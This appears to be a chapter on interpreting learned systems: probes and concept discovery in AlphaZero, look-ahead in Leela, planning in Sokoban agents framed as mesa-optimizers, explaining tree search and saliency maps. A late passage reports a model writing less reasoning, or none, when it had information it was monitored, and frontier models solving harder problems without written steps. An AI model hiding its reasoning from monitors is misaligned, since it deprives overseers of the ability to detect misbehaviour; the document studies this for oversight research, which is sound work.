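McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, leaving out its search. They defined a concept as any function that a program can compute from a position. A simple example equals 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others, such as scores for king safety and mobility, came from Stockfish 8's evaluation function, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves.

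To find out whether a layer of the network contains information about a concept, the researchers trained a probe to predict the concept's value from a weighted sum of the layer's 16,384 activations. They typically trained a probe on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. They did this for every layer and for many stages of a training run of a million steps. A penalty kept most of the probe's weights at zero, so that the probe couldn't compute complicated concepts by itself. As a control, they tried to predict the same concepts from the raw board and from an untrained network.

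Many concepts were hard to predict from the untrained network and much easier to predict from the trained one, even though AlphaZero was not trained on human games. The researchers measured success with r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe no better than always guessing the average. For Stockfish's total score, r² exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer on, according to the study's 2021 preprint. Most of the improvement came after about 32,000 steps, shortly before the network settled on sensible opening moves.

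The researchers also tried to predict the network's evaluation, v, from the difference between the two sides in the number of each kind of piece. After 128,000 training steps, the best weights were close to the values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns. King safety and mobility became important later than material. Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training and described a similar order.

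In 12 of its worst predictions of Stockfish's score, the probe rated the position as much better for White than Stockfish did. White could take Black's queen in all 12 positions. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because Stockfish's search handles them, while AlphaZero's network seems to look slightly ahead.

However, probes show only that a layer contains information about a concept, or about something that usually goes with it, not that the network uses that information. In the arithmetic network, researchers could test for use by deleting a frequency, which made the answers worse. Chess concepts are harder to change one at a time. For example, if a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network into a state that no real position produces,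 so its output may be meaningless.

The probes also covered only part of the network. Most stopped improving around layer 10 of 20, so the later layers either select moves or compute something the researchers had not listed. An automatic method for dividing the activations into components found some that people could interpret, but most components in the later layers remained unexplained.

### Teaching its ideas to grandmasters

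A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people might not have. They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one noticeably stronger, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected with lines that it rejected. A concept, in this study, is a direction v in the network's activations along which the selected line scores at least as high as the rejected ones at every step:

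v · z<sub>selected</sub> ≥ v · z<sub>rejected</sub>

For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Many directions satisfy these conditions, so the method picks the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to involve few neurons. Schut and colleagues first tried the method on known concepts with labelled examples. In the 2023 preprint, the directions they found satisfied the inequality in 99% of new comparisons for the presence of particular pieces, but in only 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Strengthening a direction inside the network also made the network's moves fit the concept better, which is evidence that the network uses the direction.

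The researchers then removed most of the candidates. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions, and trained it on some of these positions. They dropped the concept if this version didn't improve on the others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because patterns from human games could describe them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

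Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tested the remaining concepts. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
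| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The study had four players and no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the concepts. Schut and colleagues mention that the players may simply have learned to expect strange moves, although they think this is less likely with such experienced players.

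In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, so that Black would push a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakens the black king enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead, whereas the sacrifice loses without the pawn on h6. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move and an unusual pawn sacrifice, and the researchers admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common.

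The grandmasters seem to have picked up some of the network's knowledge without learning how it computes anything. This is progress towards Christiano's standard, under which the overseer should share all of the component's knowledge, but not towards Filan's. This kind of learning would also be hard to rely on for oversight, because neither the players nor the researchers could say exactly what the players had learned.

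### How much one neuron means

At the start of 2025, leading researchers in the field still expected greater assurance about AI systems to come from further progress. One unsolved problem was which parts of a network to read, because many neurons, the obvious choice, seemed to respond to unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an early image classifier that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that translate the neurons' activity into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

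In 2026, several researchers returned to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as these autoencoders' features do, and used neurons to trace which parts of a model cause a given output. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further, arguing in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one central meaning and that researchers had misread the evidence against this. The cat-and-car neuron, for example, responds to pointed, V-shaped contours, including those of flames and foxes' faces. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* describes a language-model neuron that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", whose meanings look unrelated unless one sees how each grew out of the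 last.

Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 90% of these halves had one main job, roughly 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, in 2023 but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading the results as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, since the two figures are not comparable. Even at the 70% rate, some 90,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons would still lack a single main meaning.

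Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but thought it defined "one meaning" too loosely and changed little about the overall outlook. Nanda's main concern is that explanations may be incomplete. A neuron for pointed objects might also play a part in a harmful plan whenever a neuron for socks is active, and anyone relying on a label based on its usual behaviour would miss this. The few neurons that remain unexplained could also be the ones an overseer is looking for.

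Labels for neurons also don't explain how the neurons work together. In the modular-addition network, a researcher could have labelled 433 neurons "frequency 14", "frequency 35" and so on, all correctly, without realising that the network was adding. Researchers needed the trigonometric identities to see what the neurons computed together, and nobody yet has an equivalent for a language model with millions of neurons.

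## Search, written as code and learned by a network

AlphaZero chooses moves with a tree search that uses its network's estimates. The search is far easier to read than the network, but those estimates come from training, so reading the search may explain less than one would hope.

### One round of tree search

The search builds a tree in memory. The current position is the root, and each branch is a move that leads to a new position. For every move in the tree, the program stores P, the probability the network gave it; n, the number of times the search has tried it; and Q, the average value of the positions it led to. One round of Monte Carlo tree search has four steps:

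1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest score, position by position, until it reaches a position that is not in the tree yet.
2. Expansion. It adds this position to the tree and uses the rules of the game to list the legal moves.
3. Evaluation. The network takes the new position and returns a probability for each of these moves, along with v, the result it expects.
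4. Backup. The program goes back along the path to the root. For each move on the path, it adds 1 to n and includes v in the average Q, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

AlphaGo Zero, which came between AlphaGo and AlphaZero, dropped the simulated games that plain tree search uses for evaluation and relied on a single network. *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable* quotes AlphaGo Zero's developers explaining this change.

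In the selection step, AlphaZero's score for a move is

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where N is the total number of visits to all the moves from that position, and c is a constant that people choose. Everything after Q is a bonus, which shrinks as a move collects visits.

Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has made 100 visits to three moves:

| Move | Q | P | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
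| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 70 | 0.127 | 0.627 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.071 | 0.621 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.409 | 0.609 |

For move A, the bonus is 1.5 × 0.6 × 10 / 71, or 0.127. A has the highest score, so the search picks A in the next round, a choice anyone can check with a calculator.

But the choice depends on numbers from the network. If the network had given A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.2, then with the same visits A would score 0.606 and B would be chosen with 0.693. Q also comes from the network, because it is an average of the network's evaluations. Suppose the round through A ends in a position that the network rates at 0.1. A's average falls from 0.500 to 0.494 and its score to 0.620. B now scores 0.622, so the search chooses B in the next round.

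In a match, the program plays the move with the most visits when time runs out. If it stopped after the first 100 visits, it would play A, even though B has the higher average. The network gave A six times the probability it gave B, so the search spent most of its time on A. The code explains that choice exactly, but it does not show whether the network's probabilities were accurate.

Even if the estimates were perfect, the preference for A would still need explaining, because the reason for it is spread over all the positions below A and B. There may be many of these positions. AlphaZero searched 60,000 positions a second in its matches, or 3.6 million in a minute.

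Sometimes a small part of the tree is enough. Suppose every position has 30 legal moves and White can force checkmate in two. A full search of White's move, Black's reply and White's next move covers 30 + 30² + 30³ = 27,930 moves. Proving that the checkmate is forced takes only 61 of them: White's first move, Black's 30 replies and a mating move after each. A single reply may be enough to show that some other move is a blunder. But most positions have no such proof. A's value is then an average over positions, none of them decisive, and any summary short enough to read has to leave most of them out.

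### Explaining a search to the people who use it

In *Explainable search*, Baier and Kaisers (2021) pointed out that search programs had no way to explain or summarise their plans, or to show how a plan emerged from all the possible futures the program had considered. They proposed a new line of research on this problem, and were especially interested in explanations that develop during an interaction, as a person and a program work towards the person's goals. Their follow-up, *Towards explainable MCTS* (2021), where MCTS stands for Monte Carlo tree search, addressed how to summarise those futures.

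*Explainable Search* (2023), a study of the puzzle game SameGame, observed that most explainability research still dealt with single decisions by machine learning models, and that little of it dealt with search, apart from attempts to draw the search trees.

*Enabling MCTS explainability for sequential planning through computation tree logic* (2024) explains route planning for a transport service whose users have no technical background. Computation tree logic is a formal language for statements about branching futures, such as "on every branch, the passenger eventually arrives" or "on some branch, the bus is late". A computer can check such statements against the search tree, so the explanation is true of the search. *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI* (2024) instead uses information theory to simplify the trees of AlphaZero-type programs, on the grounds that much of a program's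 reasoning is in the tree.

*Exploring Explainable Multi-player MCTS-minimax Hybrids in Board Game Using Process Mining* (2025) uses process mining, a technique companies use to reconstruct their workflows from event logs. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025) uses standard additions to the search to produce explanations that need no knowledge of the particular game. One well-known addition marks positions as proven wins or losses. With it, a program can report to a user that a move loses by force, which is much more informative than a low average score.

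Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, object that earlier methods rely on logical constraints that people must write by hand and update whenever the problem changes. They use a language model instead. Their system classifies a user's question by type and checks whether the tree contains enough evidence to answer it. If not, it extends the search in the relevant place. The language model then writes an answer based on visit counts, values and information about risk.

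In the example above, a user might ask why the program prefers A when B has the higher average. Twenty visits are not much evidence about B, so such a system could run more rounds through B before answering. If B's average stayed high, the answer would be that the program had searched a good move too little.

Lu and colleagues present their experiments as the first evidence that language models can explain this kind of search without an intermediate formal language. The language model is also a learned component, so an overseer has to check what it writes. A few lines of code can check a claim like "A received 70 of the 100 visits" against the tree. A claim like "A keeps the king safer" is harder to check, because the tree doesn't represent king safety and the language model may have made the claim up. A user couldn't tell from either claim whether the network had misjudged the positions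 below A.

### Does a chess network look ahead?

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess program built on AlphaZero's design. Its network plays well even without the tree search, with a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess using a single pass per position. The network was trained to predict which moves a tree search would visit most. It might therefore have stored the results of many searches without searching itself, as in Hubinger's example of distillation, or it might have learned to look ahead.

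Playing strength cannot settle the question, because simple patterns go a long way in chess. A knight that attacks two pieces at once is often on a good square, and a network can learn this without considering what happens next. But a network that plans should differ from one that has memorised patterns in ways that researchers can test:

- It should represent later moves in its plan, and changing these should affect its next move.
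- If one line of play stops working, it should switch to another.
- It should cope with situations unlike those it trained on.
- It may do better with more time, whereas a memorised answer does not improve with waiting.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs of later moves inside Leela's network, using about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker version could not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should contain information about h4 before the knight moves.

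The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test individual squares. They ran the network on the puzzle and again on a slightly altered board, for instance with a piece added or removed. Then they copied one square's activations from the altered run into the original run and measured how much less likely the correct move became. They picked alterations that had a large effect on Leela and a small effect on the weaker network, since changes to simple patterns should affect both.

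Copying the activations for the square where the third move ends (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect. In layer 10 of 15, the average effect would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The comparison excludes the altered square and the square where the first move ends, which matter for obvious reasons. The most influential of the remaining squares would reduce 50% only to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head in layer 12 often passes this information from the third move's square to the first move's. Attention heads are the parts of the network that pass information between squares. The researchers set this head's link between those two squares to zero, changing one number among about 1.5 million. In more than 10% of puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 links all at once had a much smaller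 effect.

Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece. The researchers counted 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move brings a rook to h4, blocking the rook heads from passing on information from that square should keep the network from working out what the rook can do there. In 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, blocks of this kind had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%.

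Finally, a simple probe could read the third move's target square from the activations with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on an untrained copy of the network, so the probe was not computing the answer by itself.

These results are good evidence that the network represents a later move and uses it. But they come from difficult puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They also did not test whether it compares different lines of play, and were unsure why the square of Black's reply seemed to matter so little.

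Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the network compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles with two good lines to which it gave about equal probability. Interfering with the square of one line's first move made the network more likely to choose the other line. Interfering with the square of the same line's third move often did so too, as expected if the network weighs the later consequences of both lines.

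Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although probes decoded the seventh poorly. The head in layer 12 seems to treat later moves much like earlier ones, as long as the squares involved follow the same pattern. It matters most when checkmate is near, while another head in the same layer is more active in other positions. This specialisation is about as consistent with a collection of learned patterns as with a general method, and Cruz says the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Researchers also can't test the network by giving it more time, because it always makes a single pass through its 15 layers.

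### When the network finds the move and plays another

Finding look-ahead in a network doesn't prove that the look-ahead decides the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if its later layers did nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some earlier layer had the right move but the final output did not. Almost half of these end in checkmate.

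The look-ahead itself works in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments and got similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. They could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and interfering with it still made the correct move less likely.

The network seems to fail on these puzzles because it is too cautious. The right move led to a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. The researchers used Stockfish's old evaluation terms to measure what each layer's preferred moves would achieve. Early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent's king, while late layers put more weight on the safety of their own.

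To test whether this shift causes the mistakes, Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations in one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment made the network solve 519 more but fail 129 it had previously solved. Caution is therefore sometimes right, and was presumably right more often in the games the network learned from.

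The hand-written search can correct these mistakes. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the value output of Leela's network, which is like AlphaZero's v, rated the position after the right move above the position after the wrong move that P favored. In one puzzle, the network gave the correct move a probability of only 5.8%. Under AlphaZero's formula with c = 1.5, this move, if untried, would have a bonus of 1.5 × 0.058 × 10 = 0.87 after 100 visits to other moves. That is higher than any score in the table above, so the search would soon try the move and discover its value.

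Sandmann and colleagues confirmed this with Leela itself. The search it uses to generate its training games gave the correct move 93.1% of the visits on average. With enough search, the full engine also finds the correct move in these puzzles during play, but the move's low P slows it down.

These results limit what an overseer can conclude from finding an algorithm inside a network. Someone who knew only about the look-ahead would have wrongly predicted that the network plays the right move in thousands of positions.

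### Planning in Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers often use the game to study planning.

The agents in these studies use a 2019 network design called DRC. Unlike MuZero, it is model-free, meaning nobody gave it a transition function for planning or trained it to learn one. For each move, the network runs its three layers three times. It also keeps some of its activations from one move to the next, so researchers can give it extra time to compute by making it wait before it acts. Six extra steps at the start of a level raise its success rate by 4.7%.

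Extra time could help for reasons other than planning, so two groups looked inside the network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish having a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from searching, which means generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best.

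Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes used only the network's activations for that square, and they did far better than probes given the board itself. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

The paths grew during the first few moves, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the network first planned an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers kept the agent still for five steps, the predicted paths became more accurate. During training, the agent began to benefit from thinking time at about the time its plans could be reliably decoded with the probes.

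To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They changed its activations so that squares on the short route read as "never" and the start of the long route read as the direction to go. As a control, they made changes of similar size using probes with random weights. They counted an attempt as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

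| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the agent the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same levels, random control | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Send a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same levels, random control | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The agent also formed plans in levels unlike any it had trained on, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appeared or disappeared partway through. Memorised solutions would not help much in such levels.

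These researchers tested their changes on hand-made levels, so Taufeeque and colleagues' results on standard hard levels are a useful check. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. Editing the plan for a box changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The agent often resisted edits that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. The figure was 82.5% when an edit counted as a success if at least one of the three other directions worked without causing such a dead end. When the editing stopped, the agent usually went back to a better plan.

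The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points per step. The circling mostly gives it more time to compute. Most circles begin within the first five steps of a level, and the plan improves about 60% faster during them than at other times. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it stood still more and spent fewer of its steps circling.

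In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found good evidence of a plan in the network but very little evidence of search. The network seemed to hold one plan and improve it. They couldn't find several plans held at once, or a value the network might use to compare them. They stated this conclusion with low confidence, and the next study changed it.

### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) shows that reading the plan no longer requires probes. The network's main activations are 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each covering the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will later leave that square in a particular direction, or in one of several directions. The channels for up, down, left and right show where a box will go.

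Because the plan was visible, the researchers could work out how the weights build it. Suppose a box has to go three squares to the right. One set of weights detects the box and activates the "right" channel next to it. Another set extends any active path by one square in its direction on each pass, so this path grows to the right. Similar weights extend a path backward from the target until the two paths meet. The weights for turns are weaker, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue straight.

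If a path runs into a wall, the wall puts a negative number on the square where they meet. The weights that extend paths then carry this negative number back along the path, erasing the path from its end and leaving room for a different route. When two routes start from the same square, each suppresses the other, and soon only the stronger one remains active. When the researchers built a level with two equally good routes and removed the weights connecting them, both routes stayed active. This mechanism for choosing between plans was missing from the earlier study.

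Several experiments support this account. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still caused a drop of 41.3%. The researchers also used the explanation to make the network work on a larger board. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they trained separately.

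A memorised list of solutions could not produce a path across a board 16 times as large. Yet the network builds its paths from simple patterns, such as "continue to the right unless there is a wall". It plans because it can combine these patterns into routes it has never seen. If the chess network works similarly, Cruz's question about planning or pattern matching may not have a yes-or-no answer, and it would be more useful to ask how freely the patterns combine.

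The Sokoban study also shows why an overseer should want to know what a learned search selects for. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points per step, so shorter solutions scored higher. But the path channels do not represent length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because a short path is complete sooner and then suppresses the alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. This mismatch between the reward and what the search selects for is harmless in Sokoban, but nobody could have found it by reading the reward function or the training code.

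Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a working example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Safety researchers had worried about such systems since 2019 because their goals might differ from the one they were trained on. The explanation is incomplete, since 21 of the 96 channels have no label. The network is also small, with only about 1.3 million parameters.

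### Search in written reasoning

Language models can also search in writing, by generating candidates and keeping one that works. Asked for two whole numbers that add up to 15 and have a product of 54, a model might write that 5 and 10 give 50, which is too small, and that 6 and 9 give 54. Sandmann and colleagues compare this with chess. The language model acts as the policy, guiding a search through possible chains of thought. Training then makes successful chains more likely, much as AlphaZero's network learns to predict the results of its own search.

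An overseer can read such a chain more easily than a tree with thousands of positions, but has less reason to rely on it. AlphaZero's code uses the tree's visit counts to choose a move, whereas a network that writes a chain may also compute things it does not write down. In the example, the model might have computed 6 and 9 immediately and included the failed attempt only because worked solutions often contain one.

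Written reasoning has still been useful for oversight. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that checking it for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only a model's actions and outputs. It also reports that many researchers worry this advantage could be lost if training changes or models get larger.

By late 2026 there was evidence that this was happening. In OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 Astra model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* adds that Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when it had information that the reasoning was being monitored, and wrote none in some simulated attacks.

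The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion about frontier models in general. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that oversight depends on are weakening, and the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the institute gave models maths problems to solve without writing any steps, and found that the best of them could solve much harder problems this way than earlier models could.

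These findings don't show that the unwritten reasoning is a search. A model that answers at once may have recognised the type of problem, or it may have tried several approaches internally, and the answer looks the same in both cases. Telling them apart would take experiments like those on Leela and the Sokoban agents, which used puzzles with known solutions and networks that store information about each square in its own place. A language model working on an open-ended task has no board for researchers to examine square by square.

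## Action selection: explaining why an agent acts

A reinforcement learning agent usually chooses an action in three steps. Ordinary code prepares an observation, a network turns the observation into a score for each possible action, and a short rule turns the scores into one action. AlphaZero adds a tree search before the final rule, and the Sokoban agents plan inside the network, but both still use the three steps.

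Greydanus, Koul and colleagues trained agents of this kind on Atari games in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017). Their code turns each frame grey, halves its resolution, crops it to 80 × 80 pixels and scales the brightness to values between 0 and 1. A network with a memory of earlier frames then produces a score for each action and an estimate of the future reward. A reader can see what information the observation code discards by reading it line by line. For example, an agent that gets only grey frames can't distinguish two objects that differ only in hue.

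### From scores to an action

Suppose the agent controls a paddle, and the network gives "left" a score of 2.0, "stay" 1.0 and "right" 0.5. Three rules for choosing an action are common. The greedy rule takes the action with the highest score. The epsilon-greedy rule does the same most of the time, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. The softmax rule gives every action a probability that grows with its score s:

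p(a) = e<sup>s(a)</sup> / Σ<sub>b</sub> e<sup>s(b)</sup>

| Rule | Left (2.0) | Stay (1.0) | Right (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Softmax | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |

Anyone with a calculator can reproduce this table, so the last step is mechanical. If an epsilon-greedy agent moves right, the complete explanation is that a random draw overrode the scores, which an overseer could confirm from a log of the draws. The overseer might still ask the people who wrote the code why ε is 0.1, or why the agent should act at random at all after training.

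None of this explains why "left" scored 2.0, or even what the number means. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes value-based methods, in which each score is a Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward after taking that action. A Q-value of 2.0 is a forecast that can be wrong. But when training adjusts the softmax probabilities directly, the scores are only relative preferences. Adding 100 to all three would leave every probability unchanged, so 2.0 can't be accurate or inaccurate.

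### What the surveys count as an explanation

Researchers have proposed hundreds of ways to explain agents, and surveys disagree about how to sort them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) uses three categories. The first, feature importance, covers the parts of a state that affected one action. The second covers the agent's training experience and its decision process, including the rewards and transitions. The third, policy-level explanations, covers long-term behaviour. The survey excludes multi-agent systems and papers that explain only the environment.

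Qing and colleagues object that these categories overlap. A policy written as a readable program explains both single actions and long-term behaviour. They sort methods by the part of reinforcement learning each mainly explains: the agent model, the reward, the state or the task. This scheme has no main category for the transition function or the agent's training.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), the most recent of the three surveys, sorts methods by what they explain and how. It includes 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a particular sequence of actions. It has no separate category for training either, and it places methods that identify influential training experiences among summaries of the policy. It came out in October 2026, but its selection of papers stops at 2024.

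*Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by how many time steps, including the actions taken in them, affect the current decision. It also covers systems with several agents.

These choices affect where a reader looks for a method. Milani and colleagues list decision-tree policies under feature importance, because a tree shows which features led to an action. Saulières lists them under whole policies, because the tree is the main result and the reasons for any one action follow from it. None of the three main schemes has a category for the rule that turns scores into an action, presumably because nobody needs a special method to explain it.

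A method's place in a survey is little indication of how well it works. Of the 238 papers that Saulières counts as directly part of the field, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method, and only 55 test them on users.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image to show which regions most affect a network's output. Greydanus and colleagues made such maps for their Atari agents by blurring one small region at a time. Their method takes a trained network and the frames leading up to a decision. It blurs the current frame around a chosen pixel, runs the network again, and compares the new scores s′ with the original scores s:

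S = ½ ‖s − s′‖²

It repeats this for every fifth pixel in each direction and displays the results as patches of colour. A second map, made the same way, shows which regions affect the network's estimate of future reward.

Suppose blurring the ball changes the three scores from (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) to (1.2, 1.4, 0.5). The differences are 0.8, −0.4 and 0, so the saliency is ½ × (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.40. A greedy agent would now stay where it is instead of moving left.

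But a change to (2.8, 0.6, 0.5) also gives a saliency of 0.40, and it makes the agent more likely to move left. If the blur raised all three scores by 1, the saliency would be 1.5, even though the agent would behave the same under either the greedy rule or softmax. A bright patch therefore shows that a region affects the scores, but not which action it makes more likely or whether it affects the choice at all. Greydanus and colleagues used scores instead of probabilities because the resulting maps were sharper. *Explain Your Move* (2019), which tests saliency on chess, Go and Atari programs, instead looks for features that are specific and relevant to the action being explained.

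The maps led Greydanus and colleagues to revise their view of how one agent played Pong, a table-tennis game. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. The maps showed that, as the agent lined up the shot, its action scores depended mostly on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise routine that worked because this opponent was completely predictable. That explanation is plausible, but the maps alone don't establish it. A more direct test would be to change how the opponent moves and see if the shot still works.

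The researchers also ran an experiment in which they knew the right answer. They trained agents to copy an expert and added a few pixels at the top of each frame, which encoded the expert's most likely action for some agents and were random for the control agents. Both groups played well, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. In all three games they tried, the saliency maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints.

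The maps also helped 31 students who watched videos of one agent of each type playing Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Without the maps, 35.5% of the students thought the control agent had the more robust strategy, and 48.4% chose the agent that relied on the hints. With the maps, 58.1% chose the control agent and 25.8% chose the other. All the students saw the videos without maps first, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the agents a second time.

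### When the game changes and the map does not

People who use saliency maps usually claim more than that a region affects the scores. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three had any additional or more direct experimental support. Some could not be tested at all, such as one paper's claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

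Atrey and colleagues suggest stating each claim so that an experiment could refute it: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behaviour. They then change the game itself rather than the pixels, for example by moving a ball instead of blurring it. A ball in a different place is an ordinary situation, but a blurred ball never occurs in real play, so a network's output for it may mean little.

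One study tested three explanations on agents trained by the researchers. The best known concerns Breakout, where strong agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks so the ball bounces around behind the wall. The tunnel is bright on the saliency map, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when the bricks are moved sideways. Instead, it faded when they were moved left and grew stronger when they were moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was, so it was poor evidence that the agent had a general concept of tunnels.

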